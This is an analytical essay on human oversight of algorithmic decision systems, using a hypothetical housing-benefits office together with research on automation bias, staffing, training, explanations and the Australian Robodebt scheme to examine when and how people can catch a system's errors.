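When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the decision. Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96%. At that rate, an officer overseeing the system would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches, and no amount of officer training would make it a good system.

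In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no use if it is not allowed to change any sentence. He argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have kept the score from judges until its accuracy improved.

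His remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. A public agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing. The agency would rule out any use that violates basic rights, because oversight cannot repair that. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Green combines the two as follows:

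| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only humans decide, and the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide, and the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

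If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show that they can oversee it. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the published justification, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must do before a city department uses surveillance technology.

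Green thinks too much human involvement could make the results worse when a trustworthy algorithm makes decisions that need little discretion.

### Other reasons to involve a person

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his objection doesn't apply to someone who studies a month of results and has the model changed. He also judges oversight mainly by whether it makes decisions more accurate and fair, though there are other reasons to want a person involved.

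Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several roles a person can play. Besides correcting errors and bias, a person may adapt a decision to an unusual situation, keep a service going when the system fails, justify the decision, protect the dignity of the people affected, or be accountable for the outcome. These roles need different people and powers, so an organisation has to know which it wants. Crootof and colleagues share some of Green's worry and warn policymakers against carelessly placing a human in the loop. They recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system.

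Dignity is a reason to let people appeal a decision against them to a human, even if the system that made it is perfectly accurate. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that powerful bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what is at stake, such as "the brutal need resulting from the loss of benefits".

This is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't justify nominal sign-off, because a clerk who confirms 300 refusals without reading them has not listened to anybody. Dignity seems to require a real hearing for anyone who wants one, and a person can hold that hearing after the system has decided. People can also contest a decision at that stage. Green's warning still applies, because many people don't know how to ask for a review or can't wait for one. An office that relies on appeals has to tell people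 they can appeal and hear their cases quickly.

Unusual cases are another reason for a human check. For example, an income register may show a salary that an applicant's bankrupt employer never paid. A person who reads her letter will understand this even if the system's designers never thought of it. Sterz and colleagues list catching such cases among the hopes for oversight, and they consider the evidence more mixed than Green does, since operators have identified system errors in some studies. Green would reply that people who see a score give too much weight to whatever it measures. Both points can be true, and they suggest sending unusual cases to a person who forms a view before seeing the score.

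### What it costs to wait for proof

The remaining objection is that a demand for prior proof may block useful systems. To help answer it, suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 applications for housing support a month, or 500 each working day. It plans to use an AI system that reads each application and recommends an award or a refusal. In tests on old applications, 5% of the system's recommendations were wrong. At that rate, it would make 25 wrong recommendations on a typical day, 15 among its 300 recommended awards and 10 among its 200 recommended refusals.

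Green accepts that algorithms can predict some things more accurately and fairly than public servants, and he opposes a blanket ban. Suppose the office's caseworkers get 8% of decisions wrong on their own, and the system would reduce this to 5%. Spending a year gathering proof would then lead to 3,600 extra wrong decisions. But if the caseworkers get only 3% wrong, adopting the system and following its recommendations would add 200 wrong decisions a month. The office can't tell which case applies without measuring its own staff's error rate, so some proof is worth having even if only the number of errors matters.

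Testing can take less than a year. The office could run the system for a month without showing caseworkers its recommendations, then compare those recommendations with their decisions. It could then give some caseworkers old applications with known answers, along with the system's recommendations, and count how many wrong recommendations they reject. The system wouldn't affect anyone's housing during either test. A short trial may underestimate how well caseworkers would catch errors once they learned the system's weak points, so a middling result could justify a limited pilot. A very bad result should stop the project, at least in its planned form.

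### A gate or a switch

An office that expects people to catch errors still has to decide where in the process to place those people. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. The process stops if the person is in the loop, a role they compare to a gate, but continues uncorrected if the person is on the loop, which they compare to a switch.

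A caseworker who must click "confirm" before the benefits office pays an award is acting as a gate, even if she gives the click little thought. She would be a switch if payments went out at five o'clock unless she stopped them. The two roles can be hard to tell apart on a screen, because both caseworkers may see the same list and buttons.

A person who can stop or adjust an automated system can intervene at different times. She can review a log of past decisions and change how the system handles future cases, or set limits in advance, such as a maximum award, and revise them with experience. To protect the applicant whose case is being decided now, she has to watch decisions as the system makes them and be able to stop one before it takes effect.

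A gate guarantees that a person acts on every decision, but she may do so without thinking, so it isn't always safer than a switch. Suppose a credit officer has 400 minutes a day for 100 decisions, five of them wrong. With a gate, she has four minutes for each decision and might catch one error. With a switch, she could spend ten minutes on each of 40 doubtful files and let the rest through. If those 40 contain four of the errors and she catches half, she prevents two wrong decisions instead of one.

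The advantage depends on choosing the right files. Forty files chosen at random would contain about two of the errors, and she would again catch only one. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to choose them, conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this has made people and the system more accurate together. A 95% guarantee can still leave the correct answer out of one set in 20, and if such a set has only one answer, the system acts on a wrong answer that nobody reviews.

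Baum and Laux apply the distinction to EU law. Read naturally, the word "solely" in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a gate, but they interpret effective oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act as a switch and a person with the preparation and ability to use it. They argue that a well-run switch can protect people better than a gate where the person approves everything. They reserve the term "human overseer" for the person acting as a switch, although many laws and guidelines also count a required approver as oversight.

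One clear advantage of a gate is that people notice when it fails, which matters most when the harm is hard to undo. If the caseworker is ill, applications pile up and somebody notices, whereas if the person at the switch is ill, the system keeps running and wrong refusals go out with nobody watching.

The same person often has to decide individual cases and watch for problems in the system as a whole. A caseworker who decides each application, for example, may also be the only person in a position to notice that the system is failing. Baum and Laux think this compromises her distance from the process, since she is part of what she is supposed to judge. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at overall results, or designing the system to show where the caseworker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

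### Layers and aims

A week-long seminar in Germany in 2025 produced a framework for organising these roles. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports that the participants regarded human oversight as the last layer of protection, heavily dependent on other safeguards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the framework in full.

It separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, anyone who works with it and the organisation's rules. In the benefits office, this is everything involved in deciding an application. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor that work and intervene in it, along with their tools and rules. The layers describe roles, so one caseworker can belong to both.

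Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with individual outputs. A caseworker rejects a wrong refusal.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with how the system performs over many cases. An analyst notices that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled, and has the model retrained.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer finds that the office has not been explaining refusals, and requires it to do so.

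The division helps planners avoid the common mistake of expecting the caseworker to do all three. She sees one file at a time and can't retrain a model.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, where the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The third is synergy, where the person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts good ones reliably enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

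An organisation should choose the aim of a human check before it designs the job. Synergy looks like a poor default, because people and AI together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. For the benefits office, error detection is a more realistic aim, with handover for days when the system is down. It is easy to forget that handover requires caseworkers who still know how to decide 500 applications a day without the system.

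### Four questions and five outcomes

These arguments suggest four questions to ask before deployment:

1. **What is the harm, and who suffers it?** "Errors" is too vague. A wrong refusal and a wrong award affect different people and may need different checks.
2. **Could a person see it in time?** Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into three conditions: the overseer has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. She also needs the ability to intervene and an intervention that is feasible in the situation. If any of these is missing, the check will fail.
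3. **Can the harm be undone?** The test is whether the affected person ends up where she would have been. Reversing the decision on paper may not achieve that.
4. **Would another safeguard do better?** The office might repair the model, add an automatic check or stop using the system for certain cases. A human check also costs money that could pay for one of these.

The answers lead to different outcomes, and one system may need several of them:

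| Answers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A person can see the harm in a single case, and it is hard to undo | A person must act before each decision takes effect, with enough time to examine it |
| A person can see the harm in a single case, and it is easy to undo | The system decides, and a person corrects it, concentrating on doubtful cases |
| The harm shows only across many cases | Someone reviews the overall results and can change or stop the system |
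| Another safeguard prevents the harm more reliably | The organisation uses that safeguard, and people deal with what it misses |
| The harm is serious, and nothing available can reliably prevent or repair it | The organisation does not deploy the system |

Organisations are most likely to avoid the last outcome, especially after they have paid for the system. Adding a human check is an easy way to avoid it, which is Green's main complaint. Sometimes a narrower deployment is enough. The benefits office could let the system recommend only awards, and send every other application to a caseworker without a recommendation.

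A tenant who is wrongly refused could lose her home before an appeal succeeds, and back payments would not return it. A caseworker can often see the mistake, because the payslips and the lease are in the file. Refusals therefore need a caseworker's approval before they take effect.

Wrong awards are easier to reverse because the office can ask for the money back, although a tenant who spent it in good faith then has a debt. A later check might be enough if it found the mistake within a few weeks. The office has no evidence yet of how quickly such a check would find mistakes, so for now a caseworker decides on all 500 applications a day. The office could later move the awards to a corrective check and give caseworkers more time for refusals.

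A caseworker cannot tell from one file that the system treats self-employed applicants unfairly, so an analyst has to compare groups of applicants. A simple program is better than a caseworker at catching outdated income records, because it can check the date of every record without getting tired and hold back any application whose record is more than three months old.

### Filling in the template

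The framework by Gaube and colleagues includes a template for documenting these choices. They suggest that users first choose the layers relevant to them and identify which they are responsible for, then describe each layer, and finally explain how its overseers monitor and intervene. The entries under each heading are examples, and users can add or remove them.

The first part covers the task layer. The benefits office might fill it in as follows:

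| Component | Benefits office |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide applications for housing support correctly and within ten working days. Risks: wrong refusals, wrong awards and unequal treatment. Results to measure: wrong decisions and waiting times. |
| AI system | Reads the form, payslips, lease and income register, and recommends an award or a refusal. Makes no decisions itself. Known weaknesses: outdated records, irregular earnings and poor scans. |
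| Humans | Caseworkers, who make every decision and may depart from the recommendation. Applicants, who supply documents and can appeal. |
| Organisation | Team leaders distribute 500 applications a day. Benefits law determines who is entitled to support. |

The second part describes the oversight layer, and the third describes a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The office completes both for each kind of oversight:

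| Component | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight task | Catch wrong recommendations before they take effect | Find faults that no single file reveals | Check that the office meets its legal duties |
| Technology | A screen with the recommendation and the applicant's documents | Weekly figures by group and type of application | Decision logs and appeal records |
| Personnel | Caseworkers, who can decide against the system | An analyst from outside the caseworkers' team, who can suspend recommendations | A compliance officer, who reports to the director |
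| Organisation | Caseworkers report repeated faults to the analyst | The analyst meets the caseworkers weekly and can contact the supplier | The officer reports every quarter |
| Monitor | Every recommendation | The weekly figures and a random sample of decided applications | Appeals, complaints and the analyst's reports |
| Assess risk | What would a mistake do to this applicant? | How many people does the fault affect, and how badly? | Does the fault breach a legal duty? |
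| Decide | Depart from the recommendation if the documents contradict it, and record why | Act if a group's refusal rate rises by a fifth without a known reason | Require a correction by a fixed date |
| Intervene | Change the decision | Suspend recommendations for the affected applications and have the model repaired | Reopen past decisions or stop the system |

Completing the tables brings up questions that a sentence like "caseworkers will oversee the system" leaves out. For instance, if the analyst suspends recommendations for self-employed applicants, someone has to decide those applications without a recommendation. Langer and colleagues describe a working group on hiring that had difficulty defining a "safe state" for a system that doesn't operate in real time. For the benefits office, a safe state could mean that affected applications go to caseworkers and no refusal takes effect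 until one of them has looked at it. The office would need spare staff for this, or applicants would wait longer for help with their rent.

Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that this responsibility could get lost between them. These trials show that the template is usable, but the framework's designers ran them and did not test whether organisations that complete the template cause less harm.

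An organisation can also fill in every box of the template and settle very little. In the published hiring example, the entry on decision rules tells overseers to rely on their training, duties and discretion, so an overseer who never intervened could claim to have followed it. The benefits office's threshold of "a fifth" is arbitrary, but anyone can check whether the analyst acted when refusals passed it. The template also has no box for evidence that the overseers can do the job. Green would want the office to add one and, before the first real application, record in it the share of wrong recommendations that its caseworkers caught in the trial.

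## Choosing overseers and giving them time and authority

The benefits office has decided that caseworkers will act on every recommendation and that an analyst will watch the overall results. It now has to find these people, train them and pay for enough of their time. The EDPS's 2025 guidance sets out measures for this, but some of them have much better support than others.

| Measure | What supports it |
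|---|---|
| Choose overseers who know the subject | Experiments, mainly in medicine, in which expertise gave partial protection |
| Show trainees cases where the system failed | Research on process control |
| Teach how the system works, what operators can do and what the oversight is for | Judgment, illustrated by accidents |
| Allow enough time for each review | Research on time pressure in aviation, with mixed results elsewhere |
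| Protect people who override | Indirect evidence from interviews and from cases such as Poland's |
| Offer stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours | Judgment |
| Look for the causes of a failure before blaming the operator | Judgment, borrowed from aviation safety |

### Who should do the job

The office could choose experts in housing benefits, specialists in how AI systems fail, or both. The EDPS argues that overseeing a credit score or a medical scan may require someone with expertise in finance or radiology. The mammography experiment partly supports this. Long experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions, but not enough.

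An experienced caseworker knows that a cleaner with three employers rarely has payslips that match the income register, and which of the two to trust. A specialist in AI failures might know that the system misreads poor scans, but not how benefits law treats a lodger's rent.

The office therefore needs caseworkers to review individual decisions and an analyst to look for patterns across them. If it can train only one group properly, it should start by teaching the caseworkers benefits law, because that takes longer to learn than the system's known faults, which the supplier can explain in an afternoon.

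Overseers also need some independence. A team leader whose performance rating depends on waiting times is a poor choice, as is the official who bought the system. The EDPS summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit the terms of supervisors such as auditors, or to rotate them, so that they don't come to favour the institution's interests. Rotation would suit the analyst better than the caseworkers, who would take a year's knowledge of the system's weak points with them when they moved.

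The type of contract also matters, because a manager can easily replace a temporary worker who disagrees too often. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderation, where subcontracted workers may have only seconds to judge a violent image and often get no counselling. It doesn't estimate how many more errors these workers would catch under better conditions. Decent conditions are justified without such an estimate, but an office should not count on better pay alone to improve its reviews.

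### What training should cover

The EDPS recommends teaching overseers how the system works, how it fails, what actions and tools are available to them, and what their oversight is meant to achieve. They also need criteria for cases that have no clearly correct answer. For practice on failures, the EDPS cites research on process control in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

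General courses look less promising, since training in AI literacy was not enough to protect physicians from a language model's bad advice. A caseworker who is warned only that AI makes mistakes won't know that this particular system reads a faint 3 as an 8.

The office can make its own practice files. If caseworkers decided cases for a month without seeing the system's recommendations, the office could compare the two and would have 10,000 recommendations, about 500 of them wrong. A senior caseworker would have to settle the cases where the system and the staff disagreed, because the staff make mistakes as well. The trainer could then pick 40 files, ten of them with wrong recommendations caused by outdated records, irregular earnings or poor scans. Trainees would decide each file and learn the correct answer immediately. The 30 files with sound recommendations are necessary because otherwise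 a trainee could get full marks by rejecting everything.

A quarter of the recommendations in this exercise are wrong, compared with one in 20 at work. The office should tell trainees this and should probably repeat the exercise every few months, since a period with few wrong recommendations at work may undo some of its effect.

Training should also explain which mistakes matter most. The EDPS contrasts wrongly flagging a legitimate bank payment, which annoys a customer, with missing a breast cancer, which can kill. In the benefits office, a wrong refusal can cost a tenant her home, so caseworkers should check refusals most carefully.

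If the system displays a score, overseers also have to know what the score means. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results and sometimes followed them without question.

Finally, caseworkers have to be able to decide applications without the system. In 2009, ice on the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 caused the autopilot to disconnect. The crew did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The EDPS attributes the crash partly to insufficient training for flying without automation. One crash can't show how much more training would have helped, but it is a good reason for caseworkers to practise working without the system before they have to. The office could have them decide one batch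 of applications a month without the system's recommendations.

### How much time each case gets

How long a proper review takes depends on the question. In the EDPS's example, checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The office should time several caseworkers on ordinary applications and use the average, including the slow applications. If four applications in five take four minutes and the fifth takes 14, the average is six minutes. A strict six-minute limit on each case would cut short the 14-minute reviews, which most need the time.

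The staffing calculation is:

reviewers needed = cases a day × minutes per proper review ÷ minutes of review per person a day

An office that handles 500 cases a day, at six minutes per case and five hours (300 minutes) of review per person, needs 500 × 6 ÷ 300 = 10 reviewers. Limiting review to five hours leaves time for breaks, training and talking to applicants. If leave, illness and training take up 15% of working days, the office must employ 12 people to have ten at work.

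Suppose the office has only two reviewers. They have ten hours between them, so they can spend 72 seconds on every case or six minutes on one case in five. The table compares three ways to use those hours. It assumes that a six-minute review catches 80% of wrong recommendations, that a 72-second look catches 20%, and that the 100 most doubtful cases contain 15 of the day's 25 wrong recommendations. All three assumptions are invented, and the office would have to measure its own figures.

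| Approach | Cases reviewed | Wrong recommendations among them | Caught | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin review of every case | 500 | 25 | 5 | Errors that take more than a glance to see |
| Random sample | 100 | 5 | 4 | Errors in the 400 cases outside the sample |
| Targeted selection | 100 | 15 | 12 | Errors in cases that looked routine |

Thin review catches slightly more errors than random sampling here. A random fifth of the cases contains about a fifth of the errors, so thin review catches more whenever its detection rate is over a fifth of the rate for a proper review, which in this case means over 16%. But thin review also puts a caseworker's approval on every file, so an applicant, a court or the director would assume that someone had examined it properly.

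A random sample catches the fewest errors, but it shows roughly how often the system is wrong, because every case has the same chance of selection. The EDPS warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices, and that a sample taken after decisions have gone out finds harm that has already happened. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and ensuring that the sample represents different groups.

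Targeted selection catches the most errors if the office can tell which cases are doubtful, but it can miss errors that nobody expected. If the system begins to misread a new type of lease with complete confidence, those applications never reach a reviewer. A sensible compromise would be to review 80 doubtful cases and 20 chosen at random from the rest. On the table's figures, this would catch about ten errors a day instead of twelve, but it might also reveal a fault outside the doubtful group.

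None of these approaches lets two reviewers keep the office's promise that no refusal will take effect without a caseworker's approval. The 200 daily refusals alone need 20 hours of proper review, or four reviewers. With two, the backlog would grow by 100 refusals a day, and after a month 2,000 people would be waiting to hear about their rent. The office can hire more reviewers, use the system for fewer applications, or accept that the approvals are partly nominal. Organisations seldom choose the last option openly, but they end up with it if they set the number of reviewers before working out how much time the reviews need.

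### Authority, and what managers do with it

A caseworker needs the power to decide against the recommendation without a second signature, ask the applicant for more documents, and put a case on hold. When the same fault recurs, she must also be able to reach the analyst, who can suspend recommendations. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues for judging authority by what happens in practice. A reviewer who can reject any output but must clear several hundred by the end of the day has less authority than her job description suggests.

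Managers can also take authority away without changing any rule, as the Polish offices that discouraged overrides did. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Suppose the system recommends refusing a tenant support, but a caseworker awards it because the payslips show a low income. Six months later the office learns that the tenant had a second job. The caseworker decided correctly on the documents she had. If her manager counts the award as a mistake, she and her colleagues will learn to agree with the system, because nobody gets into trouble for a wrong refusal that it recommended.

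Three rules would help. Managers should judge an override by the evidence available at the time. Accepting a recommendation should take as much paperwork as rejecting it. A manager who reverses an override should record the reason under her own name. Nobody seems to have tested these rules, but they would take little effort to adopt and would signal to staff that the office wants mistakes found. That signal matters because the HR staff and bankers in the European experiment put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

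### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how targets can make review ineffective. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its agency Centrelink, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined it and made 57 recommendations.

The scheme compared the income people declared while on benefits with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights of the reported period of employment. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. If her employer reported the whole year as her period of employment, the system would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had earned nothing.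 It would then raise a debt for benefits she had been fully entitled to.

The department knew early on that averaging was unreliable. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and could require information from employers. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to review at that rate. The department did not hire enough officers to check them. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, the department planned to run most cases entirely online and to reduce human involvement, or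 preferably remove it. Recipients had to find the mistakes themselves and prove what they had earned up to five years before.

#### What staff could and could not do

According to the EDPS, Robodebt staff could in theory override the system but processed notices without proper review because of targets. The commission's findings suggest that staff had less power than this. In most cases, the system was designed to raise the debt without an officer approving it first. A Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that officers who did handle cases could not freely correct them and were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the person or the employer had already provided.

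The department called the worker's claims incorrect but also introduced a manual check. The commission took the check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

Some staff did object. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists," she wrote. A year later she emailed the head of the department. She understood the error and wanted to stop it but lacked the means, so more training for officers like her would have changed very little.

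#### The targets

The commission found that the scheme's decision-makers measured its success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A pilot had indicated that 60% of the planned interventions would probably produce inaccurate debts, but the department went ahead. Karen Harfield, a general manager, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily's *top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022).

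The targets individual officers had are less certain. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, former contract workers allege that team leaders wanted at least 15 debts a week and effectively fired those who fell short. The department denied setting weekly debt targets. If the allegation is true, the target was worse than an ordinary quota for speed, because an officer who investigated a case carefully and found no debt would have made no progress toward it.

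The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission recommended that the agency genuinely consult frontline staff when it designs programmes and give them better ways to report problems. It also recommended that senior executives spend some time working in frontline service.

### The moral crumple zone

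The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in Elish's words, quoted by the EDPS.

The accident in Tempe, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, is a common example. Investigators faulted both the safety driver and Uber, but only the driver faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company, which had already settled with members of the victim's family. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised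 probation.

The driver only partly fits Elish's term. She had some control, since she could have watched the road, and many people would think it wrong to excuse her completely. But convicting her did nothing to correct the way Uber had designed her job. The EDPS recommends asking why the procedures and alerts left an operator unable to act before asking why the operator failed to act.

An official report in 2024 found that no single person was accountable for the Robodebt scheme, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024). Some senior staff had delegated unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff, and this workload was later used to explain why the department had overlooked the risks.

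The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The anti-corruption commission found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

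#### Does accountability make people more careful?

Overseers might become less attentive if an organisation responded to Elish's argument by never blaming them. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

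Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Professionals may gain less from such a reminder because they already know that their work matters. But pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

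Accountability therefore seems worth keeping, but its value depends on what people have to answer for. Intense pressure to deliver made Robodebt's managers attentive to savings. The caseworker should answer for whether she read the documents and acted on what they showed. Blaming her for every wrong refusal the office issues, however little time she had, would probably lead her to protect herself by writing longer notes.

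### Dividing the responsibility

A fair division gives each party responsibility for what it can change. The table applies this to the benefits office (the deployer) and its supplier (the provider). The last column lists what each party needs from the others before it can fairly be blamed.

| Party | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Examining the evidence in each case, deciding on it and reporting repeated faults | Six minutes on average, the documents and the authority to disagree |
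| Manager | Workloads, targets and the treatment of overrides | Enough reviewers, or permission to slow the work down |
| Deployer | The decision to use the system, the budget for oversight and the decision to stop | Honest information about the system's weaknesses |
| Provider | A system that people can check and correct, and disclosure of its known faults | Reports of failures from the deployer |

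Suppose a tenant loses her home because the office wrongly refused her application. The income register still listed her old job, although a letter in her file showed that it had ended. If the caseworker had ten minutes for the case and never opened the letter, the caseworker is at fault. If the manager had doubled the caseworker's caseload that week to clear a backlog, the manager is mostly responsible. If the office had bought the system but funded only two reviewers and told the manager to keep up, most of the responsibility is the director's. If the supplier knew that its system gave the register more weight than newer documents and didn't say so, it shares the blame with whoever else failed.

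Several parties can be fully at fault for the same refusal, so a careless caseworker doesn't excuse an understaffed office. The office should work out who is responsible for what before the tenant loses her home, because afterwards everyone has a reason to blame somebody else. Before the system goes live, the director could sign the staffing calculation and name the person who must hold back refusals on any day when fewer than four reviewers are working.

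## Designing the review so that errors can be seen

The benefits office now has caseworkers who know benefits law, have an average of six minutes per case and are allowed to disagree with the system. They can still miss a wrong recommendation if nothing they see shows that it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability. The office can make errors easier to detect by changing what the screen shows, the order in which it shows it, and what a caseworker must do before moving on.

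### Explanations

If the system gave a reason for each recommendation, a bad reason might reveal a bad recommendation. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers made up the recommendations and attributed each to a different model, so that no clinician could form an opinion of one model's accuracy. Five specialists had scored the drugs for each patient as 1 (best choice), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

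The explanations varied. An "empty" one mentioned only that the recommendation came from the patient's diagnosis codes. Others listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, or gave specialists' rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Clinicians who had no recommendation scored 0.357 on average. With one, they scored as follows:

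| Explanation | Recommendation correct | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

This experiment suggests that no explanation reliably protected clinicians from bad advice. The EDPS cites it as a sign that simple explanations may encourage overreliance, but the results support that less well. The score fell significantly, from 0.357 with no recommendation to 0.262 with a wrong recommendation and a list of four facts. But wrong advice without any explanation also lowered it, to 0.298, and the differences between the explanations were too small to rule out chance. Clinicians felt about as confident after wrong advice as they did with no advice, so they could not have relied on their own doubts to notice the error.

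*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for results like this. It argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. Suppose an AI system claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, she can check the claim only by solving the maze. If the system highlights a path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

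Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In all five tests where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer with a confidence score had also been enough. However, Fok and Weld themselves classified which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Four of the five successes involved answering questions and the fifth involved a maze, so none was a decision about a person.

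Many of the failed explanations showed how much each fact had influenced the answer. A caseworker who reads that income contributed most to a refusal learns how the system reached the refusal, but not whether the income figure is correct. A link to the relevant line of the payslip would let her check it in a few seconds.

This works less well when the reason is that something is missing. The system can point to the lease that supports an award, but if it recommends a refusal because it found no proof of rent, it has nothing to point to. The caseworker has to search the file herself to check that the system didn't miss any proof, so these refusals need more of her time.

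The effort needed to check an AI's answer also affects how much people over-rely on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, because people then had a reason to use them. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when a correct answer earned a bonus. They conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. If so, a caseworker who skips the payslips because the document viewer takes 40 seconds to open may be acting sensibly, and a faster viewer might help more than another warning about automation bias.

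The benefits office could also take a simpler approach and use the AI system only to read income, rent and household size from the documents. The law determines who is entitled to support, so an ordinary program can apply the rules once it has the correct figures. A caseworker can check a figure much more easily than an overall judgement. The EDPS similarly notes that many scholars prefer models that people can understand directly, such as sets of rules, for high-stakes decisions.

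### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A caseworker who first sees that the AI recommends "refuse" may read the file looking for reasons to refuse. To avoid this, the office could hide the recommendation until she has recorded her own decision.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image. Others had to enter their own findings before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them.

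Radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their findings, rated the AI as less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first made them more independent, but not better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, this independence also led them to reject some advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Even so, seeing the AI's findings from the start brought only marginal gains, because the radiologists also accepted some of its mistakes.

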